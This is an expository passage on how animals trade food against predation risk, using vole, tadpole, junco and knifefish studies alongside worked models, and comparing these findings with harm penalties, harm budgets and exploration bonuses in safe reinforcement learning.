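Researchers can also infer how much extra food makes up for danger from how a group divides itself between a safe feeding site and a dangerous one. Without danger, animals that move freely should spread out until each gets the same amount of food (the ideal free distribution). If a predator is near one site, fewer animals feed there, and each gets more. The difference in intake between the sites is the energetic equivalent of risk.

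Suppose two feeders each supply 60 items an hour to a group of ten fish. Six fish at the safe feeder get 10 items each, and four at the dangerous one get 15 each, so 5 extra items an hour offset the danger for each fish. If that figure stays the same, the dangerous feeder must supply 85 items an hour to attract five fish, because the five at the safe feeder would get 12 each and the five at the dangerous one would need 17 each. Abrahams and Dill (1989) used this approach with guppies. They measured the energetic equivalent of the danger from how the fish divided between two feeders. When they added food to the risky feeder to offset the danger, the fish used it more.

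However, a trade-off between food and danger measured in one tank on one day may not apply to a richer tank or a larger group. *Ideal Free Distributions under Predation Risk* models a group of animals choosing between a safe patch and a risky one. If present conditions have no effect on what the animals expect later, adding food to both patches draws more of them to the risky one. If they can expect the conditions to last indefinitely, adding food has the opposite effect, plausibly because a permanent increase in food raises V, so each animal has more to lose by dying. When both patches are dangerous, crowding also matters, because each animal in a more crowded patch is less likely to be the one caught.

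### Voles with nowhere safe to feed

Most experiments on food and danger offer a choice between safer and riskier places. Eccard and Liesenjohann (2008), in *Foraging Decisions in Risk-Uniform Landscapes*, instead made the whole feeding area equally safe or equally risky. They tested 12 male bank voles, one at a time, in an indoor arena of 9 square metres with 25 trays of millet mixed with sand. In the safe condition, a low wire mesh covered the feeding area. The risky condition had no cover, which small rodents treat as a sign of danger from birds of prey.

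The voles foraged for about as long without cover as with it, 690 seconds on average compared with 660, but without cover they concentrated on fewer trays. They spent half their time in 24 per cent of the trays, compared with 40 per cent when they had cover. They also took less food without cover, 0.51 grams compared with 0.72, because they kept foraging in trays they had already partly emptied.

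Eccard and Liesenjohann attributed this to the missed opportunity cost. In a safe landscape, a vole can gain by looking for mates or defending a territory, so it leaves each tray early. When every activity outside the nest is dangerous, it loses little by staying at the tray. They rejected the danger of travelling between trays as an explanation because the distances were short. But the mesh covered both the trays and the ground between them, so the experiment could not separate the danger of feeding from the danger of travelling.

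*Among-individual differences in foraging modulate resource exploitation under perceived predation risk* (Eccard, Liesenjohann and Dammhahn, 2020) reports a later experiment that separated danger at the food trays from danger on the way between them. Common voles fed from two trays at opposite ends of an arena, with cover over the trays, the ground between them, both or neither. When the ground was open, the voles emptied the two trays less evenly, whether or not the trays had cover. When only the ground had cover, they moved between trays more often and fed more evenly than when everything had cover. Danger on the way therefore probably explains at least part of the concentration in the earlier experiment. Danger at the trays instead led the voles to leave more food in the tray they had used most.

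The type of predator matters too. In Liesenjohann and Eccard's (2008) *Foraging under uniform risk from different types of predators*, bank voles visited an average of 24 of 25 trays with cover and 11 without it. The smell of a weasel reduced how much they ate, from 0.62 to 0.46 grams, but not how many trays they used. On their first outing without cover, however, they visited 7 trays with the weasel smell and 15 without it, so the two dangers together reduced how widely they sampled.

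A learning agent with a fixed weight λ on harm might not behave like the voles. If every tray carries the same hazard μ, the penalty λμ is the same for each and cancels out when the agent compares them. The penalty may keep the agent at home, but once the agent is out, it provides no reason to concentrate on a few trays. For that, the agent needs a separate estimate of the danger of moving between trays.

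Eccard and colleagues attributed 37 to 39 per cent of the variation in the voles' foraging behaviour to lasting differences between individuals, after allowing for body mass and sex where these mattered. They also cite a meta-analysis in which 20 per cent of studies using giving-up densities found no trade-off between food and safety.

### Dangerous periods and safe ones

Ecologists call the pattern of perceived danger across a habitat the landscape of fear. In *Dynamic landscapes of fear*, Palmer, Gaynor and colleagues (2022) describe the evidence for it as mixed and stress that danger varies in time as well as space. An owl hunts at night, and a pack of wolves may stay in a valley for a week and then leave. An animal that cannot find a safe place may still be able to wait until the danger falls.

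Lima and Bednekoff (1999), in *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, proposed the risk allocation hypothesis to explain how animals should divide their feeding between dangerous and safe periods. Under this hypothesis, an animal's response to a predator depends on how dangerous the rest of its life is. An animal that is rarely in danger can hide until the danger passes and make up the lost food later, but one that is often in danger has to feed even during dangerous periods.

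A small model makes the prediction exact. Let e be feeding effort, between 0 and 1, and let the hazard in a period be m·e², so that doubling the effort quadruples the risk. Dangerous periods have four times the m of safe ones, and the animal must average an effort of 0.5 to meet its needs. To get this food at the least risk, it should equalise the extra hazard from one more unit of effort in both kinds of period. That extra hazard is 2me, so effort in safe periods should be four times the effort in dangerous ones. If danger fills a fraction p of the time, then

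p·e_d + (1 − p)·4e_d = 0.5

where e_d is the effort in dangerous periods. When p is 0.1, e_d is 0.14. When p is 0.9, the formula would require an effort above 1 in safe periods, which is impossible. The animal therefore feeds as hard as it can when it is safe and makes up the rest in danger, with e_d at 0.44. The average hazard in this table takes m as 1 in safe periods.

| Share of time that is dangerous | Effort in danger | Effort in safety | Average hazard |
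|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 50 per cent | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 90 per cent | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

An animal that often meets predators should therefore be bolder at any given moment of danger than one that seldom does. The hypothesis also predicts that as dangerous periods become worse, an animal will shift effort from them to the safe periods. If danger fills half the time and m in the dangerous periods rises from four to nine times its value in the safe periods, effort falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in danger and rises from 0.80 to 0.90 in safety.

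The small model leaves out how long each period lasts. Suppose an animal burns 0.5 units of food per day, gains one unit per unit of effort, and carries 2 units in reserve. Danger is present on 10 per cent of days. If dangerous days come one at a time, an animal that forages with an effort of 0.14 loses 0.36 units on each, which its reserve easily covers. If they come in blocks of ten, the same effort uses up the reserve before the end of the sixth day. To last all ten days, the animal needs an average effort of at least 0.3.

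Higginson and colleagues included this kind of persistence in a more general model in 2012. According to *Animals balance threat of starvation with threat of predators to stay alive* (2012), a University of Bristol summary, the length of good and bad periods was the critical factor for survival. An animal can wait for good times to feed if conditions change quickly, but if predators stay for long periods, it should almost ignore them to avoid starving. The model also predicts that predators kill many animals just after good conditions return, when food is plentiful and the animals are still hungry enough to take risks.

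### A mixed experimental record

One of the more demanding tests of the risk allocation hypothesis used pool frog tadpoles. In Van Buskirk, Müller and colleagues' (2002) *A test of the risk allocation hypothesis*, the researchers moved tadpoles back and forth between tubs holding one or four caged dragonfly larvae, which eat tadpoles, and tubs holding none. The tadpoles spent 17, 50 or 83 per cent of their time in the tub with a predator. Pool frogs seemed well suited to the test because they must reach a minimum size before their pond dries up, and hiding slows their growth.

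The tadpoles were 21 per cent less active in tubs with predators, so they noticed the danger. But they did not become more active in the safe tub when the other tub grew more dangerous, and they did not become bolder as they spent more of their time with a predator. Van Buskirk and colleagues suggested that the hypothesis might apply better when dangerous periods are long compared with the time an animal needs to collect its food.

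Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto (2010), in *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior*, reviewed the evidence on the risk allocation hypothesis. Experiments on cichlid fish consistently supported it, but only one of two closely related crayfish species behaved as predicted. Some experiments may have been too short to test the hypothesis, since an animal that can go without food for the whole trial has no reason to feed in danger. *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis* raises the further possibility that foragers lack the cognitive capacity to respond optimally to changes in danger.

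Habituation can produce the same behaviour. A blackbird in a busy park may let people come close because it has learned they are harmless, or because it could not feed enough if it fled from everyone. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto describe a study that separated the two explanations by testing the birds' responses to a novel threat, a radio-controlled vehicle, as well as to people. Both processes contributed. Elk provide clearer support because wolves, unlike people in a park, do kill them. In winter, elk were less vigilant in areas where they met wolves more often.

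Recent danger also affects later foraging, though not always in the same way. Liesenjohann and Eccard's voles ate more and used more trays when they had just come from riskier conditions, as if catching up, but the effect was gone by the second day. People in *Using computer games to explore foraging-predation trade-offs and spatial learning in humans* showed a more lasting caution. Players who started in a safe game made about five fewer visits to food patches when it became dangerous, while those who started in a dangerous game made only about two more when it became safe. The voles had real food to make up for, which may explain part of the difference.

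### The right value of λ

Brown's price V/V′ is the forager's equivalent of λ, so the models above can test whether one fixed λ is enough. Suppose an agent chooses between the fish's two habitats by maximising g − λμ. It prefers A when

2 − 0.02λ > 5 − 0.10λ

which means when λ is above 37.5. The disease adds 0.05 to both hazards and so subtracts 0.05λ from both sides, leaving the threshold at 37.5. An agent with a fixed λ will never move from A to B because of the disease, although the fish should.

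The fish moves because the disease lowers the value of its life in units of food. Its reproductive value, V, depends on its chance of reaching full size, which grows by a factor of exp(μ/g) with each unit of growth. V′/V therefore equals μ/g in the best habitat, and the value of the fish's life in units of food is g/μ. Without the disease, this value is 2/0.02, or 100, and the fish should choose A. With the disease, it is 5/0.15, or about 33, which is below the threshold, so the fish should choose B. Background danger should therefore make the fish accept more risk for the same growth.

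A single λ works well if the background stays the same. In the risk allocation model with danger 10 per cent of the time, an agent that maximises food minus λ times hazard, with λ at 0.93, chooses exactly the right efforts, 0.54 in safety and 0.14 in danger, without a special rule for dangerous periods. An equal cap on the hazard in every period does worse. When half the time is dangerous, a capped agent that gets enough food faces 11 per cent more hazard than necessary, because it feeds too hard in dangerous periods and not hard enough in safe ones. This favours a harm budget averaged over time, as long as the designers can accept the risk in each period.

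When danger is present 90 per cent of the time, the right λ falls to 0.28. An agent that keeps λ at 0.93 averages an effort of only 0.18 and starves. An agent that uses 0.28 where danger is rare gathers more food than it needs and faces 3.6 times the necessary hazard.

A Lagrangian algorithm would adjust λ, but only to fit its harm budget. Suppose the designer sets the budget at 0.27, the lowest average hazard at which the agent can feed itself when danger is rare. If danger is later present 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm lowers λ to about 0.55, and the agent averages an effort of 0.30. It still starves, because it now needs an average hazard of at least 0.81 to get enough food. The designer would have to raise the budget, or make the food requirement the constraint and have the agent minimise harm.

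The length of dangerous periods also matters, since two environments can be dangerous for the same share of the time and still call for different behaviour. The standard update for λ does not account for how long the danger has lasted or how much food the agent has left. A designer can address this by including the agent's food reserves in its state and counting starvation as a loss of all future reward. The agent can then learn to feed more boldly as its reserves run down, even if λ stays the same.

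## How hunger, reserves and time left change the risk worth taking

A hungry forager should often take more risk, but ecologists use the word "risk" for two things. One is variance, the spread of possible outcomes around their average. A flower that holds two drops of nectar half the time and nothing otherwise has the same average as one that always holds one drop, but more variance. The other is danger, the chance that a predator kills the forager. Either can occur without the other, since a feeder with a variable supply of food may be in a safe garden and one with a steady supply may be under a hawk's perch. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* stresses that the theory of how much an animal has to lose concerns danger, not variance.

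### Gambling on food

A small bird in winter cannot feed at night, so it must reach dusk with enough reserves to last until morning. Suppose it can feed at either of two places with the same average yield but different variance. Under the energy budget rule, the bird chooses the steady place if the average yield is enough to survive the night, and the variable place if it is not, because then only an above-average yield would be enough.

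The z-score model, which David Stephens published in 1981, derives the rule. It assumes that the bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the bird needs R units to survive. The distance between what it needs and what it expects, in standard deviations, is

z = (R − m)/s

The lower z is, the better the bird's chances. A larger s brings z closer to zero, which lowers z when it is positive (R above m) and raises it when it is negative (R below m). In this example, both places yield 10 units on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 4.

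| Units needed by dusk | Chance of falling short, steady place | Chance of falling short, variable place |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 per cent (z = 2) | 69 per cent (z = 0.5) |
| 8 | 2 per cent (z = −2) | 31 per cent (z = −0.5) |

The choice matters less when the bird is far from its threshold. If it needs only 2 units, it falls short about 2 per cent of the time at the variable place and almost never at the steady one. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, argue that natural selection then has little effect on the choice, so a well-fed animal that ignores variance is weak evidence against the rule.

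Thomas Caraco and colleagues first tested the rule in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small American sparrows. Caraco then used a related species in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981). In an aviary at 10 °C, a junco ate about 765 millet seeds over a ten-hour day to keep its weight steady. Caraco let each bird feed for 90 minutes, withheld food for one to four hours, and then fed it at a rate that would exceed, roughly match or fall short of its needs for the rest of the day. The bird repeatedly chose between a dish with a fixed number of seeds and one whose number varied around the same average, for example two seeds versus either none or four.

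On the generous ration, the juncos preferred the fixed dish in 26 of 34 tests and the variable dish in two. On the poor ration, they preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20. When food roughly matched their needs, they had no clear preference in 16 of 30 tests. Temperature can have the same effect as a change in rations. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions* describes a 1990 experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos preferred the variable option when it was cold and the fixed one when it was warmer.

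The juncos' choices went in the direction the rule predicts, but the rule's arithmetic doesn't explain them well. On the poor ration, a bird would have eaten about 270 more seeds by dusk, but it needed about 602. If it had chosen the none-or-four dish every time, the standard deviation of its total would have been only about 23 seeds, so neither dish gave it a realistic chance of reaching 602. The birds may have followed a rule of thumb that works in the wild, where a good patch can stay good for hours and one lucky choice can make up a large shortfall.

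Later experiments gave the rule uneven support. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count from Kacelnik and El Mouden's *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (2013), in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. Lim and colleagues note that the negative results tend to come from larger species, for which a night without food is less of a threat. Body size does not explain a second problem, which concerns the order of an animal's choices. The rule predicts that a forager choosing repeatedly will never abandon the variable option after a loss, because the loss makes it more likely to need a lucky gain. But monkeys and people often stay with an option after a win and leave it after a loss.

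Houston and Rosenström also reject the idea that low reserves always favour a gamble. An animal that must survive many more days does badly if it starts the next one with almost no reserves, so it needs more than just enough food to survive tonight. An animal with enough food to survive but not to breed may do best with a moderate gamble, which could give it enough to breed without dropping it below the survival threshold. This could explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variance.

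### More to lose, and less time to lose it in

To include danger, the forager's calculation must track reserves and time together. Let V(x, t) be the reproductive value of an animal with reserves x at time t. In one step, option i kills it with probability zᵢ and otherwise yields an uncertain amount of food eᵢ, while the animal burns c. Then

V(x, t) = maxᵢ (1 − zᵢ) · E[V(x + eᵢ − c, t + 1)]

The value is zero whenever reserves run out, which accounts for starvation. At the final time T, V(x, T) is the expected number of offspring for an animal that finishes with reserves x. The factor 1 − zᵢ accounts for predation, and the average over eᵢ accounts for variance.

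A simple case shows how assets and deadlines affect caution. Suppose a young animal will have as many offspring as its size at the end of the season. It grows one unit a day in a safe place, and today only, a dangerous place offers two. If its size is x and n days remain after today, it will finish at x + n + 1 if it stays safe, and at x + n + 2 if it makes the trip and survives. The trip is worth making if the chance of death is below

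1/(x + n + 2)

An animal of size 3 with five days left after today should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. An animal of size 13 with the same time left should accept only 5 per cent, because it has more to lose. An animal of size 3 on the last day should accept up to 20 per cent, because it no longer has five days of safe growth ahead.

The ecologist Colin Clark predicted in 1994 that an animal becomes more cautious as it accumulates assets, meaning whatever adds to its future offspring, and that it generally accepts more danger later in the season. Both predictions are part of the asset-protection principle.

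The two effects work against each other as an animal grows. If the animal of size 3 grows safely for five days, it reaches the last day at size 8, and the most risk it should accept is still 10 per cent. Houston, McNamara and Hutchinson derived a general result of this kind in *General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation* (1993). An animal that must reach a fixed size should minimise its risk of death per unit of growth, which is the μ/g rule. An animal that must survive to a fixed date should, under baseline conditions, behave the same way throughout, a result they call the risk-spreading theorem. This makes sense when danger rises increasingly steeply with effort. If the hazard is the square of effort, two days at an effort of 0.5 add up to a hazard of 0.50, while a day at 0.2 and a day at 0.8 add up to 0.68.

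The balance no longer holds if food intake varies by chance or if an animal's size affects its danger. Ludwig and Rowe analysed animals that become safer as they grow. When the slow-growth habitat has less danger per unit of growth, a small animal should start there and move to the more dangerous habitat, where it grows faster, once its size gives it some protection.

*Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002) uses a dynamic programming model of young salmon that must survive the winter. With constant growth conditions and a linear relation between size and winter survival, the model gave the same results as Clark's. Adding field data on the environment and a different fitness function strengthened asset protection but fundamentally changed the seasonal pattern of effort. For example, if food is usually poor in midsummer, the fish should forage harder in spring, when the deadline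 is still far away. The right effort therefore depends on expected seasonal conditions as well as on size and days remaining.

### Does condition change caution in real animals?

The best overall evidence comes from *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, by Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues. They combined 126 studies in which researchers altered animals' diets and then tested how the animals responded to predators, new objects or unfamiliar places. Animals in poorer condition had on average about a 26 per cent greater tendency to take risks (95 per cent confidence interval: 15 to 38 per cent).

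The results varied widely between studies, and we should expect exceptions because a well-fed animal may be stronger or quicker to escape, which makes the same trip less dangerous for it. Ecologists call this state-dependent safety. In the example above, good condition would lower both the risk the animal should accept and the risk it faces, and whether it makes the trip depends on which falls further.

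Poon and Crampton (2026), in *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, tested whether a deadline strengthens the effect of poor condition on the risks an animal takes to feed. The sand knifefish lives for up to two years in Amazonian streams and breeds in only one season, at the end of its life. It feeds at night and hides in the sand when the moon is bright, probably because predators can see it then. The researchers recreated moonlight in laboratory tanks and varied how much food they gave 23 adults and 21 juveniles.

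Under a full moon, adult fish in poor condition stayed active longer than those in good condition. On moonless nights, condition made no detectable difference to adult activity, so adults in poor condition were not more active in general. Condition did not predict juvenile activity on either kind of night. This fits the prediction, since juveniles have much longer to recover before they breed.

Other species fit these predictions less well. In *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, yellow-necked mice did not explore an open arena in the way expected under asset protection. *Beaked whales and state-dependent decision-making* also found no sign that whales in poor condition put feeding ahead of avoiding predators.

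### Why small birds stay thin

Fat protects a small bird from starvation but makes it less manoeuvrable and so easier for a hawk to catch. The bird therefore has to balance these two risks when it decides how much fat to carry. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, compared the weight of British great tits since 1950 with the number of sparrowhawks, which changed markedly over the period, and linked the birds' weight to the danger from hawks. The changes in weight came from individual birds adjusting their weight, not from hawks removing the heavier ones.

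Long-term records of birds' body mass can reflect several causes. Birds keep smaller reserves when predators are abundant, but *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* explains that warmer winters also reduce the need for fat. Experiments can separate the two causes. In *diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk*, researchers automatically weighed wild great tits while exposing them to model sparrowhawks. The birds delayed gaining weight until later in the day, which keeps them light for longer but leaves less time to recover if they find little food in the afternoon.

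*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reports simulations in which foragers that adjusted their behaviour to their reserves kept those reserves below the maximum, even when extra weight did no direct harm. Finding that a bird stays thin therefore doesn't prove that fat is dangerous. The great tit experiment is better evidence of that danger, because its results fitted a change in flight performance better than a change in time exposed to predators.

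According to *Mass-dependent predation risk as a mechanism for house sparrow declines?* (2006), house sparrows' weight does not follow the pattern that would minimise starvation. The birds also respond to predators, which may leave them particularly vulnerable if their food supply becomes less predictable.

### Hungry explorers

Hunger can also determine which animal explores first. In *Energy state affects exploratory behavior of tree sparrows in a group context*, Lee, Kuo and Chu (2016) released wild sparrows in groups of four into an unfamiliar aviary with food hidden under small piles of sand. In each group, two birds had gone without food for about 13 hours and two had fed freely. The birds first took cover in the plants, and the first landed on the ground after more than ten minutes on average.

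A hungry bird was the first to leave cover in 36 of 42 sessions. Before any bird had found food, hungry birds started about 2.5 exploration bouts per session and fed birds started almost none. When the food was in ten scattered piles, hungry birds found 136 piles and fed birds found 70. When it was in two large piles, the difference was too small to be conclusive. Fed birds often waited and then landed near the others. While they were on the ground, they ate as fast as the hungry birds.

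The experiment shows that hunger affects how readily a sparrow tries something new. The standard exploration bonus, β/√n, lacks this feature because it gives an agent the same reward for trying something new whether its reserves are full or nearly empty. The experiment had no predator, so it cannot show how much danger hunger would make a sparrow accept.

Learning agents can develop this kind of dependence if they can sense their reserves. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, used an evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network that steered simulated foragers. Each forager could sense its own reserves, nearby food and other foragers, whose presence might mean that food was close. When the researchers removed all the food, the foragers formed groups, which were tighter when their reserves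 were lower. Fixing the network's internal signals at values representing low reserves made them gather sooner. The simulation had no predators, and the foragers' only goal was to end with as much food as possible, so it does not test how agents trade food against danger.

### A harm budget that ignores state

A fixed limit on risk can be too strict for an animal near failure, like the vole at dusk, and too loose for one with much to lose. In the growth example, a 5 per cent limit would stop an animal of size 3 from making a trip with a 10 per cent risk on its last day, even though the trip would raise its expected offspring from 4 to 4.5.

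An animal of size 43 with five days left after today should accept at most a 2 per cent risk of death. The safety constraint would allow a trip with a 4 per cent risk, which would reduce the animal's expected offspring from 49 to 48. An agent that treats growth as its reward and relies on the constraint to limit the risk of death would make that trip.

A limit that applies only on average still permits isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets a limit for each step, based on the remaining budget, the time left and the context.

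The simplest such rule would divide the remaining harm budget by the number of steps left. With 6 units left for 12 steps, the agent could cause 0.5 units of harm per step. If it was careful and reached the last two steps with 5 units unused, it could cause 2.5 per step. It would be allowed to cause more harm near the deadline only because its unused allowance was about to expire. Clark's animals also accept more danger near the deadline, but for a better reason, since they have less future left to lose.

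Researchers can also make the remaining budget part of the agent's state, so that it learns a different action for each amount left. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this approach and rules out actions that the remaining budget cannot safely support. With discounting, the budget b changes after harm c to

b′ = (b − c)/γ

If the remaining budget b is 10, the harm c is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the new budget is still 10, because harm at the next step counts for only nine tenths as much. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Sauté RL, a 2022 method that also tracks the remaining budget. Sauté RL changes the reward so that the agent aims to stay within the limit on practically every run, not just on average.

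The agent's state must include its reserves as well as its remaining budget, because the budget limits how much harm the agent may still cause but doesn't show how much it needs to risk. Suppose an agent has enough budget for one more dangerous trip. Taking the trip today would earn 1 unit of reward, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent will run short tomorrow and need the trip to avoid a loss of 10. Saving the trip is therefore worth 3 units on average. An agent that tracks both its budget and its reserves can learn to save it.

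A running total of harm can leave out fatal dangers altogether. An agent that survives ten trips, each with a 5 per cent chance of death, has recorded no harm and still has its full budget, although it had a 40 per cent chance of dying. Designers would have to subtract each trip's estimated risk from the budget instead of the harm that resulted.

### Reckless by design

An agent that becomes bolder as its reserves fall has no built-in limit on the risk it will accept. The vole with three units at dusk will die if it stays under cover, so it should come out even if it has a 99 per cent chance of being caught. The vole risks only its own life, but a delivery robot that treats a flat battery as total failure could take the same kind of risk on a crowded pavement and endanger other people.

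Using up a harm budget can have the same effect. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Sauté RL treats all violations as equally bad, so the agent may learn little from them. Once such an agent exceeds its budget, it may have no reason to prefer a small further harm to a large one.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) deals with agents with a budget of turns, text or calls to other software. The agent can read how much of its budget remains. Most of the training methods let the agent overspend and learn from the result, sometimes with a penalty. Learning this way is reasonable when mistakes only add computing costs that a company can absorb, but not when they cause irreversible harm.

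Designers can keep a separate limit on harm to people that does not loosen as the agent's reserves fall. They can also make failure less bad for the agent by letting it stop safely and wait for help. Suppose success is worth 1, stopping is worth 0.8 and death is worth 0. An action that has probability z of killing the agent and otherwise succeeds is then worth taking only if z is below 20 per cent. If stopping were worth 0, it would be worth taking at any z below 100 per cent.

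Birds may have a similar alternative to gambling. A reviewer of Caraco's junco paper suggested that in a chronically poor environment, a bird might survive better by reducing its energy needs and continuing to avoid risk. An agent must keep enough of its budget to take the safe alternative. In two of the environments used to train the budget-aware agents, ending the task uses some of the budget, so to stay within its limit, an agent must stop before the budget runs out.

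## What information is worth when gathering it can kill

An animal's reserves and deadlines affect how much danger it should accept for a meal. It should also accept some danger to explore an unfamiliar place, because what it learns there can improve its later choices. The value of information is how much it is expected to improve later decisions. Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* that information is valuable only if it leads the animal to change its behaviour for the better.

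### The price of a day's trial

In this invented example, a forager knows a patch that yields 1 unit of food a day. An untried patch has a 0.3 probability of yielding 3 units a day and otherwise yields nothing, and one day there reveals which. The forager survives from each day to the next with probability 0.95, so it can expect 20 days of feeding, counting today, and 20 units of food if it stays at the known patch.

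It could instead spend today at the unknown patch and then use whichever patch is better. The trial yields 0.9 units on average. From tomorrow, a surviving forager can expect 60 units if the new patch is good, and 20 if it has to go back to the old one. The plan is worth

0.9 + 0.95 × (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20) = 31.3

The trial is worth 0.9 units today, 0.1 less than the 1 unit the forager would get without it. After the trial, the forager averages 1.6 units a day instead of 1. It can expect 19 more days, so the information is worth 19 × 0.6, or 11.4 units.

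Suppose a predator kills the forager with probability z on the trial day, before the forager eats. The trial plan is then worth (1 − z) × 31.3, which is more than 20 as long as z is below 36 per cent. If daily survival is only 0.5, the known patch is worth 2 units and the trial plan 2.5 before accounting for z, so the limit on z falls to 20 per cent.

Background mortality therefore makes this forager more cautious, unlike the young fish, which could shorten its exposure to disease by growing faster. A trial doesn't shorten the forager's exposure, and most of the benefit comes later, if the forager lives to use what it learned. When daily survival falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the value of staying at the known patch falls by a factor of 10, but the value of the information falls by a factor of 19.

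These limits assume that the danger lasts only the trial day. If the new patch is just as dangerous on every later visit, a forager with a daily survival probability of 0.95 should accept a daily risk of only about 6 per cent, because it must take the risk again each time it uses what it learned.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The forager in the example explores without an exploration bonus. The trial is worth making because the forager's plan includes how it will act on the result. A Bayes-adaptive decision process extends this reasoning to any problem by including the agent's beliefs in its state, along with its position and reserves. These beliefs are probabilities for each way the world might be. An action changes the agent's position and produces an observation, which changes the beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour* (McNamara, Green and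 Olsson, 2006) describes animals in the same terms. An animal starts with a prior opinion, based for example on the range of patch qualities it has met before, and sampling turns this into a posterior opinion.

Let p be the forager's probability that the new patch is good. With a daily survival of 0.95, the trial plan is worth

(1 − z)(19 + 41p)

The forager should go if this is more than 20. If the trial is safe, it should go even when p is as low as 2.5 per cent. If the trial carries a 20 per cent risk of death, p must be at least 15 per cent.

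Evidence is usually less clear than in this example. Suppose a good patch provides food on only half of all days. One empty day then lowers p from 0.30 to 0.18, and a second lowers it to 0.10. A forager may give up on a good patch after a few unlucky days, which can still be the best decision given what it knows.

The method requires a lot of computation. Ten patches that can each be untried, good or bad give 59,049 combinations of beliefs, before counting the forager's reserves. Exact solutions are therefore practical only for small problems, such as the one in Shen and Dayan's model of mice near an unfamiliar object.

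### Life expectancy and the worth of learning

Sigrunn Eliassen, Christian Jørgensen and Jarl Giske modelled the effect of life expectancy in *Exploration or exploitation* (2007), which forms part of Eliassen's doctoral thesis, *Foraging ecology and learning* (2006). In this work, exploring generally sets learners back early in life, and they use the knowledge later. Eliassen concludes in the thesis that foragers should put less effort into gathering information as their life expectancy falls. Foragers that do little sampling harvest more early in the season, but their estimates of the environment are less accurate later.

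A forager that gathers information travels to more patches, loses feeding time as a result, and may leave good patches too soon. In a 2009 model without predators, Eliassen and colleagues found that using information can do harm. They compared foragers that left a patch when food became slow to find with foragers that always left after a fixed time. When food came in a few large items, the fixed-time foragers did better, because chance finds misled the others. For example, an arctic fox that finds a dead reindeer learns little about where to find another.

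Short lives also discouraged learning in other simulations, with some exceptions. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* compares lives of 500 and 50 time steps. Learning evolved less readily in the short lives, and where it did evolve, the animals spent fewer steps on it but a larger share of their lives. In *The importance of life history and population regulation*, long-lived animals learned more for themselves and copied others less, but the effect of lifespan largely disappeared when learning for oneself carried little penalty. Liedtke and Fromhage (2019), in *Need for speed*, found that short lives can favour better learning ability when an animal must learn a skill to reach a food source, since a slow learner would die before benefiting. A short life can therefore favour fast learning even where it makes prolonged exploration a bad choice.

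Evidence from real animals is less direct. In *Boldness predicts an individual's position along an exploration–exploitation foraging trade‐off*, Patrick, Pinaud and Weimerskirch (2017) tracked 276 wandering albatrosses by GPS from an island in the southern Indian Ocean. They scored each bird's boldness by its response to an approaching person, from no reaction to standing up. Bolder birds tended to explore and shyer birds tended to forage intensively in each food patch, although the link was weak. Neither strategy gave a reproductive advantage.

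This makes it unlikely that one level of exploration is best for every albatross, but the study provides little evidence about danger. Albatrosses are top predators, and an animal's response to a strange object or person can be unrelated to its response to predators. *Foraging across the life span* (Mata, Wilke and Czienskowski, 2013) reports a trend towards less exploration with age in people doing two search tasks. Having less time left to live could explain the trend, but so could other effects of ageing.

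### What a fixed bonus leaves out

The standard bonus, β/√n, depends only on n, the number of past tries. For an action the agent has never tried, n is zero and the bonus is infinite, so the agent tries it whatever the danger. The designer can keep the bonus finite by including the current try in n, which gives the first try a bonus of β.

In the example with two patches, the bonus that leads to the right choice is the value of the information minus the expected loss from dying in the trial. The agent compares today's food at the known patch, 1 unit, with the expected food at the new one, 0.9 units, plus the bonus, so the trial is worth making if the bonus is above 0.1.

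| Daily survival | Risk of death in the trial | Right bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 20 per cent | 5.1 |
| 0.95 | 40 per cent | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 per cent | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 40 per cent | −0.4 |

With β fixed at 1, the agent makes the trial in all six cases, including the two where it should stay away and the one where it should be indifferent.

Making β proportional to 1/(1 − γ) partly solves this problem. If the designer sets γ to the true daily survival probability, agents with shorter expected lifetimes get a smaller bonus. But β stays constant over the agent's life, so an agent with a known last day would still explore on that day, when information is worth nothing.

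Adding death to the agent's world model does not fully solve the problem either. The agent then expects no reward after death, but it still collects the whole bonus for the fatal trial. If β is above 20 in the example, the agent prefers a trial that is certain to kill it over a lifetime at the known patch.

Optimism has a similar weakness. *The Glass is Half-Full* describes simulated foragers that began with different estimates of an unfamiliar environment. Over a long period, foragers that could learn and remember places did best if they started optimistic, and it hardly mattered how optimistic they were. As the period became shorter, extreme optimism hurt their performance more.

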